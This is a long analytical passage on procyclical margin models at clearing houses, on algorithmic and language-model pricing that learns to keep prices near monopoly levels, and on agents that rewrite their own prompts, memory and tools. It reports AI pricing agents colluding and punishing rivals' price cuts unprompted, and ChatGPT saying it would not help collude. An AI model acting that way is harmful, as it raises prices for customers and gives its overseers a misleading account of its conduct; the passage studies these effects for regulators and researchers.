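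| Day | Fall in price | Estimated volatility | Largest position per firm | Sales by all firms the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.56% | 275 million | 2.66 billion |
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.47% | 174 million | 1.58 billion |
| 2 | 4.8% | 2.66% | 161 million | 0.09 billion |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.58% | 166 million | None |

The news accounts for a 5% fall, but the price ends up 17% lower. If each billion sold lowered the price by only 1%, the total fall would be 7.7%, and nearly all the selling would be over in a day. The rule does the most damage in a market with few buyers. In a real market, investors with cash and no such limit might buy on day 1 and stop the fall.

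On day 1 every firm's software correctly measures an 8% fall, but the firms caused that fall. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, which comes from how people in a system respond to events and not from outside the system. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when crowds walked over it on its opening in 2000. As the walkers adjusted to the sway, their movements synchronized and made the bridge sway more. An engineer who tested it with one walker at a time would have found nothing wrong. A bank that tests its VaR model on its own portfolio has much the same problem, because the test leaves out how its rivals' reactions would affect prices.

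Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen worked out the theory for traders who use borrowed money in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). A lender requires a margin, a share of each position that the trader must pay for with capital, so

position × margin ≤ capital

A trader with capital of 10 and a margin of 10% can hold a position of 100. If the price falls by 4%, the trader loses 4, and the remaining 6 supports a position of only 60. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call the resulting cycle of losses and sales a loss spiral. If the lender also responds to the fall by raising the margin to 15%, the trader can hold only 40. The higher margin leads to more sales, which make the price more volatile and raise the margin again. They call this cycle a margin spiral, and the two spirals reinforce each other.

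Their argument that margins make matters worse depends on lenders being unable to tell whether a price fell because of bad news or because someone short of cash had to sell. A lender who knew the price had fallen only because of forced selling would expect it to recover, and might sensibly ask for a lower margin. Software that estimates volatility from past prices can't make that distinction, because it treats an 8% fall the same way whatever caused it.

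### How a clearing house sets margin

Trading in shares and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) often goes through a clearing house. The clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so traders don't have to worry about one another's solvency. It collects two kinds of margin. Variation margin settles price changes that have already happened. Traders who have lost money pay it, usually every day, and in derivatives markets the clearing house passes it on to those who have gained. Initial margin is collateral that traders post in advance, to cover losses if one of them defaults and the clearing house needs a few days to close that trader's positions.

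A simple version of the calculation extends the VaR formula:

initial margin = 2.33 × daily volatility × √(days to close the position) × position

The initial margin on a position of 100 million is 3.3 million, assuming a volatility of 1% and a two-day horizon. After a 5% fall, the position is worth 95 million, but the RiskMetrics estimate of volatility rises to 1.56%, which raises the initial margin to 4.9 million. The trader must provide 5 million in variation margin and another 1.6 million in initial margin on the same day. The 5 million goes to another trader, who can spend or lend it, while the clearing house holds the 1.6 million.

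The margin models that clearing houses actually use vary widely. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022), by three international bodies of central banks and financial regulators, reports on a survey of the great majority of clearing houses. For exchange-traded derivatives, they allowed one to five days to close a position and aimed to cover between 99% and 99.87% of possible losses. Some used VaR, while others used the average of the losses beyond it. They also used very different lengths of past data. People make these choices, which determine how sharply margin rises.

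### March 2020

The best evidence on how such models behave in a crisis comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Variation margin payments to clearing houses rose from about $25 billion a day to a peak of $140 billion. Required initial margin increased by roughly $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March, according to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025). The increase varied widely between markets:

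| Market | Increase in required initial margin |
|---|---|
| Shares | More than 300% |
| Derivatives traded on exchanges | 62% |
| Interest rate swaps and foreign exchange | About 20% |

To find out how much of this came from the models, BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO asked clearing houses to recalculate margin as if traders had kept the positions they held at the beginning of March. Margin on these unchanged portfolios rose about as much as actual margin, so most of the increase came from higher volatility and the models' response to it, and little came from extra trading. After the middle of the month, margin on the unchanged portfolios was higher than actual margin in some markets, which suggests that traders had cut their positions.

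The speed of the increase mattered as well as its total. The largest five-day increase averaged about a third, and exceeded 50% at some of the largest clearing houses. Daily calls for initial margin peaked at over 20 times their earlier average. Only 46% of the banks and brokers surveyed had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's margin call before it arrived.

This supports the first half of the spiral, from volatility to margin. The evidence for the second half, from margin to forced sales and lower prices, is much weaker. More than half of the clients surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash because of margin. Some needed far more than they had expected, and clients sold more assets and borrowed more against securities than before to meet margin calls. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found that clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks had intervened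 to support the markets in which they borrowed, and nobody knows how much they would have sold otherwise. The client survey was also small.

The higher margins worked as clearing houses intended. Unlike in 2008, there was no widespread concern that traders would default, so the tightening may have prevented a panic about defaults, though it also added to the demand for cash.

### Stress since 2020

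Commodity markets went into crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Energy and agricultural prices reached extremes in some markets, and clearing houses raised initial margin rapidly. Commodity traders complained to regulators that they could not predict the changes.

In the most extreme case, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours on 8 March 2022, to over $100,000 a tonne, as traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy. The exchange's clearing house calculated that it would have to call for almost $20 billion in margin that day, according to the High Court's 2023 judgment in the hedge fund Elliott's case against the exchange. The exchange instead suspended trading and cancelled the day's trades. The margin call would have resulted mainly from the price itself, so the case provides little evidence about models that adjust their own settings.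 It does show that people can still intervene drastically when they find an automatic decision unacceptable.

Something close to a loss spiral occurred in Britain in September 2022. Government bond prices fell, and pension funds that had borrowed against them had to provide more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise it, which lowered prices further, until the Bank of England began buying bonds. ISDA, the trade association for derivatives users and dealers, cites this episode and March 2020 as evidence that margin can rise too sharply and unpredictably for traders to plan ahead.

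Two later shocks look milder, though the public figures are less detailed. Share prices fell steeply in April 2025 after the United States announced broad new tariffs. Figures in Clarus' *Record Q1 2026 CCP IM disclosures* (2026) imply that initial margin on exchange-traded derivatives at ten large clearing houses was about $512 billion at the end of March 2025. ION's *What's new in CCP disclosures* (2026) puts it at $582 billion at the end of June, about 14% higher. But these figures cover only the last day of each quarter, so they miss any peak in April. Margin rose another 7.7% in the following quarter, which suggests that part of the earlier increase came from growth in trading.

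In March 2026 the Iran war unsettled markets again. NSCC, the clearing house for American shares, received $11.8 billion in variation margin on its worst day of the quarter, the news service Risk.net reported in *Iran war drives record CCP margin calls*. Its peak in the first quarter of 2020 was $7.3 billion, but American shares were worth much more by 2026, so the same percentage fall would have produced a larger call. Required initial margin at 25 clearing houses rose 9.2% over the quarter to a record $1.4 trillion, according to Risk.net's *Iran turmoil lifts CCP margin to new peak*.

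The 9.2% increase is far below the 40% increase of March 2020. The shock may have been smaller, or the models may have started from a more cautious level because their data still included 2020 and 2022. These totals aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart, and nobody has published a frozen-portfolio comparison for 2026 like the one for March 2020.

### Raising margin in calm times

To limit these jumps, Article 28 of European Union Regulation 153/2013, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires clearing houses to avoid disruptive changes in margin when possible and to use at least one of three tools. A clearing house can add a buffer of at least 25% to the margin its model calculates, and let traders use it up when calculated margins are rising significantly. It can give at least 25% weight to observations from periods of stress. Or it can keep margins at or above the level that ten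 years of past volatility would imply.

Suppose a model calculates a margin of 4 million in calm times and 8 million in a crisis. Data from stressed periods alone would give 10 million, and ten years of data would give 5 million. Treating the stress weight as a simple average of two margins, the tools work out like this:

| Tool | Margin in calm times | Margin in the crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
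| None | 4 million | 8 million | 100% |
| 25% buffer, fully used up in the crisis | 5 million | 8 million | 60% |
| 25% weight on stressed data | 5.5 million | 8.5 million | 55% |
| Ten-year floor | 5 million | 8 million | 60% |

All of the tools make the jump in margin smaller by making traders post more collateral before a crisis, but none of them lowers the margin during it. Traders bear the cost of the extra collateral every day, so they may object to the tools in a long calm period, when it seems pointless.

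Each tool still requires human judgement. With the buffer, someone has to decide when margins are rising "significantly" and when traders must build the buffer up again. With stressed data, someone has to choose which periods count as stress. The ten-year floor needs the least judgement, but it changes as its window moves forward. The Covid-19 crash will drop out of the window in the spring of 2030, and if the years since have been calmer, the floor will fall without anyone having decided to lower it. An alert baseline shifts in the same way when data from a healthy server drops out of its window.

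Most clearing houses already used at least one tool of this kind in March 2020, some because the law required it and others by choice. Margin generally rose by less than the volatility of the main prices behind it. This is consistent with the tools having helped, but BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO did not run the same models without them. About 40% of the clearing houses had set a ceiling on how fast margin should rise, ranging from 25% to 80% over five days. The largest increase averaged about a third, so margin would often have broken a 25% ceiling.

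ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, has since reviewed the rules. In *Review of RTS No 153/2013 with respect to procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023), it considers, among other things, whether clearing houses should apply the tools to every material risk.

### What a slower model costs

An engineer could also damp the response by raising lambda from 0.94 to 0.99. After the 5% fall, the volatility estimate would then rise from 1% to only 1.11%, and the trader with the 10 million limit would face a cut of 10% instead of 36%. This is clearly better if the fall was a single bad day.

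If it was the start of a lasting crisis, the slower model leaves the clearing house exposed. Suppose true volatility jumps from 1% to 3% and stays there. A one-day margin that should fail to cover losses on 1% of days would fail about this often:

| Trading days since the jump | Lambda 0.94 | Lambda 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 9% |

After six weeks, the faster model has almost caught up, but the slower one still fails nine times as often as intended. Neither helps on the first day, which is an argument for the tools that raise margin in advance.

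March 2020 provides a measurement of the same trade-off. Traders who deal directly with each other, without a clearing house, mostly calculate initial margin with the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), which ISDA maintains. Its designers made it conservative and slow to respond, and the industry updates its settings periodically, not daily. Average collateral under the rules for such trades stayed between $43 billion and $51 billion from February to April 2020, while clearing houses were raising their requirements by 40%. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO then asked banks and brokers how often a one-day change in value had exceeded the margin they held against it:

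| Month in 2020 | Share of cases in which margin was too small | Average shortfall in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1% | Under $5 million |
| March | Over 5% | Over $100 million |
| April | Under 2% | Under $20 million |

This stability led to margin shortfalls, but they were limited. Those serious enough for firms to consider correcting came to a little over $400 million, against total SIMM margin of more than $130 billion in June. No large trader defaulted in those weeks, so the losses the shortfalls would have caused in a default are unknown.

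The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of market trade different products and the figures come from a sample of firms. Also, if faster models protected clearing houses better, those that raised margin most should have had the fewest shortfalls, but BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found no clear relationship. Several clearing houses for exchange-traded derivatives more than doubled their margins and still had large shortfalls, so a badly designed model can apparently change margin abruptly and still react too late.

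Most clearing houses put their own protection first in this trade-off. International standards support this, since they require clearing houses to collect enough margin first and to limit swings in margin only as far as is practicable and prudent. This ranking makes sense because the failure of a clearing house could bring down many of its members. But while a sharp increase in margin protects the clearing house, the losses from the sales that follow fall largely on others. A clearing house can state its objective accurately, pursue it well and still make a crisis worse, because the objective doesn't include effects on the rest of the market.

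### Overriding the model

People at clearing houses sometimes override the models that set margin. In a survey of 28 clearing houses, 42% had done so since 2020, some on far more days than others. They changed settings such as the minimum volatility, the number of days allowed for closing a position or the share of losses to cover. Some wanted more protection than the model gave, and others wanted to slow an increase in margin. A clearing house may also raise margin before an election, so that traders pay while markets are quiet rather than on the night of a surprising result.

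About 68% had a process for deciding on an override, but few had a specific trigger. Typically, staff notice that the model is performing badly and pass the decision up to the chief risk officer, a risk committee or the board. Staff can still do most of what the sceptics about delegated configuration say people no longer can, partly because clearing houses keep comparing margins with actual losses, so they get evidence of failure within days.

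Overrides make margin harder to predict. Even a fund that has carefully modelled its clearing house's formula may have set aside the wrong amount of cash if a committee changes the result. In a few cases traders got no warning and hardly any explanation afterwards. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO therefore proposed in January 2025 that clearing houses write down who may override a model and by how much, review each override, and explain the reasons to the members affected.

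The original proposal would also have made the total size and duration of overrides public. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin* (2025), a summary of the responses, reports that some clearing houses objected. They said this could start a "race to the bottom", in which they avoided prudent adjustments for fear of standing out. The final version gives those totals to regulators only. This is a reasonable compromise, but traders who want to know how often a clearing house departs from its model will have to work it out from the explanations they receive.

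Under a separate proposal, each clearing house would assess together how well its margin covers losses, how much it costs traders, and how sharply it responds to volatility. A margin increase above a set size could then trigger a review of the model, giving people a reason to examine it before it fails. After March 2020, without such a trigger, 79% of clearing services had neither made nor considered changes to their margin methods or their process for intraday margin calls.

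### Letting traders see the next call

The January 2025 proposals also call for margin simulators, programs that let traders calculate what they would owe. Of the clearing houses surveyed, 82% already offered one, but only 14% of those let users test a stressed market. With the others, a fund could look up today's margin but not what it would owe if March 2020 happened again. Under the proposals, simulators would cover some of the clearing house's stress scenarios, including past crises, and the main extra charges.

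This approach leaves the model unchanged and tries to break the spiral later, by giving traders time to find cash so they don't have to sell. Some public authorities worried about a "false sense of security" and about better simulators adding to procyclicality. The second worry is plausible if many funds see the same large margin call coming and sell early to avoid it. A simulator also can't predict an override.

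CPMI and IOSCO, two of the three bodies, began turning the proposals into guidance with a consultation that ran from 6 May to 30 June 2026 (CPMI-IOSCO, 2026). They propose adding the material on simulators, governance and overrides to their existing guidance for clearing houses. They also propose adding new figures to the data that clearing houses publish, including how much margin rose and how much volatility rose over the same period for the most important contracts. CPMI and IOSCO say the additions clarify acceptable ways to meet existing standards and are not new standards. They would encourage clearing houses to publish the new data within 12 months of the final version.

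Both sides of the market objected. According to Regulation Asia's *Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures*, ISDA complained in July of watered-down language and said the proposals on simulators fell short. CCP Global, which represents clearing houses, called the new disclosures misleading and wanted clearing members to be included. Binding rules on simulators may come sooner in the EU. In early 2026, ESMA published final draft standards on what clearing houses must tell users about simulators, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA final draft RTS on margin transparency requirements and clearing costs* (2026).

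### Authorising margin models in the EU

EMIR 3, a 2024 EU law, requires firms above a certain size to obtain authorisation before they use or change a model that calculates initial margin on derivatives that do not go through a clearing house. Separate rules govern the clearing houses' own models. In March 2020, margin jumped at clearing houses but was stable on the derivatives that the new requirement covers.

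Under the European Banking Authority's *Draft Guidelines on the authorisation of initial margin models* (2026), a firm needs a new authorisation for a fundamental change to the model's design, its use, or who is responsible for checking it. The firm does not need one to recalibrate existing risk weights by a method that the authorities have already approved. Once people have approved the method, the weights can change without their involvement, much as under the AI Act's exemption for changes that a provider planned in advance.

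This is probably the only workable rule, because an authority has three months to decide on a change, and margins that waited that long would be useless in a crisis. The draft also addresses small updates that add up. A firm applying for authorisation of a change must list the updates it has made without needing approval since the last authorisation, unless they no longer matter. But a firm that only ever recalibrates would never have to apply, so it might never submit a list.

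The EBA suggests that the guidelines should apply to the largest firms from 1 January 2028 and to the smallest from 1 January 2029. Until then, under a no-action letter the EBA published in December 2024, national authorities are not to prioritise enforcing the authorisation requirement. The EBA also plans to collect regular data on how SIMM performs, with December 2027 as the first reporting date, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA consults on reporting framework for validation and monitoring* (2026).

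The EBA already validates SIMM once for the whole EU because it is the only model of its kind in wide use, and its validation team was ready to start on 1 March 2026, according to Central Bank of Ireland's *The EBA decision on arrangements for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association* (2026). A national authority that examines one bank can see whether that bank's margin is adequate, but not what happens when hundreds of firms raise their margins together. The EBA is better placed to examine that effect, because an update to SIMM changes the requirement for all of its users. This uniformity is also a risk, since an error in the model would leave them all short of collateral at once.

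## Does choosing the objective settle what the system will do?

Officials who authorise a margin model can read its method, but a shop that lets learning software set its prices may have nothing comparable to read. The shop states a goal, usually profit, and the software works out a pricing policy by trial and error. Profit is a clear and lawful goal that software can measure exactly, so pricing is a fair test of whether people control a system by choosing its objective. In several experiments, software given only that goal has learned to keep prices well above the competitive level.

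### How software learns a price

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989. The software keeps a table with a value for every combination of a situation and an action. In pricing, the situation might be the prices both sellers charged in the last round, and the action is the price to charge now. The value is an estimate of all the profit that will follow, with later profit counting for less. After each round the software updates one entry:

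new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and two shops both charged 60 in the last round. One shop's table gives a value of 100 both to staying at 60 and to cutting the price to 55. If the shop stays at 60, it earns 5, and the best value in the next situation is again 100:

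0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (5 + 0.95 × 100) = 100

If it cuts, it wins customers and earns 7. But the other shop's software answers price cuts with cuts of its own, so the best value in the next situation is only 95:

0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (7 + 0.95 × 95) ≈ 99.6

The cut earned more in that round but now has the lower value, so the software will tend to stay at 60, although nobody programmed it to avoid a price war. It has to try prices that look worse, or it would never find a better one, so it picks many prices at random at first and fewer over time.

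### Two sellers that keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices and saw only the previous round's prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, knew nothing about the market in advance and were instructed only to maximise profit.

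Two benchmarks show how well they did. Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when each picks its best price for a single round, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices. The index is

profit gain = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive)

If a seller earns 140 where competition would give 100 and monopoly 150, the gain is 40 / 50, or 0.8 of what a perfect cartel would have added.

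Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% throughout. For one representative combination, they also changed the market:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand varying at random | 70–80% |
| One seller entering and leaving at random | Under 60% |
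| Two sellers that give future profit little weight (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both programs had been charging 1.78, against a cost of 1, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first ended up worse off for doing so. Many economists treat this pattern of punishment, not high prices alone, as the mark of collusion. When the programs could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a cut, they priced almost competitively.

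All 1,000 sessions of the representative experiment used the same objective, market and settings, but the programs arrived at different policies. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of the sessions, and that price varied between sessions from 1.62 to 1.97. In the rest, the sellers charged different prices or their prices moved in cycles. Someone who knew the objective and every setting could have predicted high prices, but not which price a seller would charge or how it would react to a rival's cut.

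### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on competition. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station priced, and found that most of these changes happened around the time the software spread. But a station might adopt software because its market is changing, and its margin might have risen anyway. They therefore relied on adoption by each brand's headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

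In a 2020 working paper from the same project, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 9% on average, and only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would be a little over 2 cents.

If the software had only estimated demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits software that weakens competition, though the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not inspect the policies. The experiment used simple tables, but the stations' software, Pricecast Fuel, uses neural networks, according to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023).

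### Language models that set prices

A merchant can now give the goal in plain English. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in almost the same market. In each of 300 rounds, each seller's model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The instructions made maximising the user's long-run profit the model's top priority. They did not mention retaliation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

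The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. Even the second version's average profit was equivalent to a gain of about 0.55 on Calvano and colleagues' index. The reminder added no new information, since the model also answered correctly under the first version when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more. A merchant could easily have written either version without expecting the wording to affect the price.

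Fish and colleagues then reset the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and fell by about as much when the sentence was about undercutting instead. The concern about price wars in the model's notes was therefore one cause of the high prices, although the researchers could not say where in its training that concern came from.

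The result still held in February 2026, when Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 after two years of progress in the models. The average price was 1.79, compared with about 1.47 under competition and a little over 1.9 under monopoly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them without being told to. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models colluded by communicating with one another. Some companies have adopted generative AI for pricing, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods.

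### Slow learners and artificial markets

Critics of the early experiments pointed out that the programs took far too long to learn. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. They replied that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train software in simulation before using it. Later work gives a stronger answer. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more efficient learning method can reach high prices within 50,000 rounds. If sellers changed prices every five minutes, the times would be:

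| Software | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | About 850,000 | 8 years |
| Frick's method | 50,000 | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | 300 | 1 day |

Training in simulation has a weakness, though. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with a new opponent, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way to coordinate. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

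The markets in these experiments are also very simple, with few sellers and mostly stable demand. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms use it widely. The German study found higher margins in a real market with different software, which answers part of this objection.

More recent critics accept that prices are high but dispute the cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the original punishment pattern, then switched off learning and tested the programs' fixed policies. They concluded that the punishment deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising seller would have chosen, and that prices stayed high because the programs never tried the cuts that would have been profitable. Frick's results fall between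 this explanation and the original one. Punishment made one-round price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations, and in the others the available gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows theoretically that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices without any punishment.

Customers pay the same price whichever explanation is right. The dispute matters more to regulators, because a test for punishment would miss high prices that don't depend on it.

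### Why the goal leaves the policy open

Elkan's formula gave one threshold for each pair of costs because the cost of a missed fraud did not depend on other shops' software, but the most profitable price depends on what rivals' software has learned. If a rival always charges the competitive price, a seller earns most by charging it too. If the rival matches every cut and every rise, the seller earns more by keeping its price high. Meanwhile, the rival's software is learning from the first seller's prices. "Maximise profit" therefore has many possible outcomes, and chance events during learning help determine which one the sellers reach.

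Sellers can affect one another even if their software ignores competitors. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) examines this case. Suppose a shop that raises its price by 1 loses 10 sales a day if its rival's price stays the same, but only 2 if the rival raises its price too. If the two programs happen to raise prices together while they experiment, each will estimate that a rise loses 2 sales instead of 10. Both will then charge too much, even though neither has punished the other. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier work that calls this "collusion by mistake".

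A goal also leaves out whatever its author did not think to include. A shopkeeper who would never agree prices with a competitor may not think to tell the software that. The shopkeeper chose only the end, and the means can harm customers and may put the shop in legal trouble. People who believe that choosing the objective gives control can reply that the shopkeeper asked for profit and got it. The profit was real, unlike the high scores of agents that game their tests, so this is a good reply as far as the shop's own interests go.

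### Constraints, tests and outcomes

One remedy is to add what the goal left out, such as a limit on price. Many commercial pricing tools let a seller set a maximum price, and in the simulated market a ceiling of 1.60 would have kept both sellers well below the monopoly price. But a ceiling low enough to protect customers would reduce the seller's profit, so few sellers would choose one. Hiding past prices from Calvano and colleagues' programs removed most of their gain, but software that ignores its rivals can still end up with high prices for the other reason.

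Constraints stated in words are less reliable. Economic theory predicts that sellers will compete harder if they care less about the future, so Fish and colleagues instructed the model to prefer early profit to later profit. The average price was about 1.69 with or without that instruction, and the model's notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often with it. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help sellers collude, and a cautious merchant might well have believed it.

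Testing the learned policy before release is more promising, because a tester can freeze it, force a rival to cut its price and observe the response. But the test needs a realistic opponent. Calvano and colleagues' programs at first looked fairly competitive with a new partner, so they would have passed a short test. Both sides have to keep learning during the test, for tens of thousands of rounds if they learn slowly. A seller also can't simply borrow its rival's software. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice not to disclose information about pricing algorithms publicly, since regulators might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could instead demand the algorithms from the firms and test them together in a simulation of the industry.

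Monitoring outcomes avoids having to interpret the policy. A manager would learn very little from a table of 3,375 values, and even less from a neural network, but anyone can follow a margin. It is harder to know what the margin would have been under competition, since it can also rise because costs have fallen. The German study suggests one benchmark, which is to compare stations that have competitors with stations that don't. *Learning to Charge More* mentions another proposal, a statistical audit that regulators could run on the data the algorithms collect. Someone outside the firm probably has to do the monitoring, because a station owner whose margin has risen by 28% has little reason to object to the software.

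### Who answers for the price

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only when competitors have some form of agreement. Software that learns by itself may reach high prices without one. According to *Learning to Charge More*, high prices set by algorithms that never communicate are therefore generally lawful. Recent cases have instead depended on whether competitors fed confidential data into the same software.

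The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department, the company may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement does not ban the software or require anyone to examine what it has learned. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2 November 2026) reports that the department has since reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and that a court has let a group of state attorneys general continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

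Two federal appeals courts have reached different results on Cendyn's hotel-pricing software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels, as Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), decided on 29 July, the Third Circuit revived a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City. The guests who sued allege, but have not yet had to prove, that the hotels supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures and followed the software's recommendations 90% of the time. The court repeated that similar prices alone do not establish an agreement. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus in such rulings that a claim can survive if it alleges that competitors pooled confidential data, and that courts will otherwise dismiss it.

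In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of 14 May 2026, Glad, the Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, applied the same reasoning to language models. He said intent lies in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, whoever wrote the code. He warned companies that "The model did it" is no defence of their compliance, and that they need someone who understands how their pricing technology works. But he announced no new legal theory. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* points out that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 case, in which poster sellers on Amazon had agreed prices and written code to carry out the agreement, ended in a plea deal.

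The European Union's ban on cartels is somewhat wider, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for illegal pricing even when an algorithm set the price, because the algorithm remains under the firm's control, much as an employee does. A firm may still adapt independently to the prices it sees. The AI Act adds little, because ordinary retail pricing is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III.

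Suppose two petrol stations buy separate pricing software, share no data and instruct the software only to maximise profit, and both their margins rise by 28%. Neither owner has agreed to anything, so both would probably not be liable under current law in Europe and the United States, even though drivers pay what they would if the owners had met to fix the price.

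## What stays fixed when an agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools?

The pricing programs in those experiments filled in a table of values, but the code that updated the table never changed. An agent, which is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, can edit its own instructions, its tools and sometimes the procedure by which it improves itself. Fixed limits and change plans give people control over such an agent only if it cannot edit them.

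### What can change without retraining

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set in training, and also on the text and software around it. Suppose the online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The weights stay frozen, but four other parts can change from one day to the next:

| Part | What it is | Invented change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The written instructions the model receives | Apologise first if a parcel is late |
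| Memory | Notes on earlier cases, which software adds to the prompt when they seem relevant | A customer was pleased to get a voucher |
| Tools | Programs the agent can run | A new script that tracks parcels |
| Workflow | The order in which the agent does things | Draft three replies and send the best |

Personal assistants and coding agents now build up such material over days or weeks, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. Some agents change even faster. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools during a task.

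*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists readability as an advantage of changing the text around a model instead of its weights. The shop's manager could open the agent's notes and understand them, unlike a pricing program's table. But there may be a lot to read, since the paper's own method produced text of up to 86,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a novel.

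### How a program rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves prompts by trial and error. One of their examples is a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt for the second search was a single line. GEPA improves such a prompt in five steps:

1. It runs the system on a few example questions and records the reasoning, the searches, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
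2. It gives these records and the current prompt to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
3. It runs the same examples with the new prompt, and discards the prompt if the score does not rise.
4. If the score rises, it adds the new prompt to a pool and tests it on a separate set of examples.
5. It picks a prompt from the pool and starts again. When it has used up its budget of runs, it returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

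In the last step, GEPA picks at random among the prompts that do best on at least one example, so a prompt that comes second on every example is never picked. Prompts that lead on more examples have a higher chance. If only two prompts qualify, and one leads on 30 examples and the other on 10, their chances are 75% and 25%. If GEPA always picked the prompt with the best average, it could use its whole budget refining one idea.

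The one-line instruction grew into a page of advice. For example, if the question was about a whole region but the first search found the population of only a small parish, the model should search for the region next. Across six tests, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53 to 65 out of 100. With a smaller model, it raised the average from 45 to 55, while reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached only 49 and used about six times as many runs. Reinforcement learning did better on one of the tests, which covered competition mathematics.

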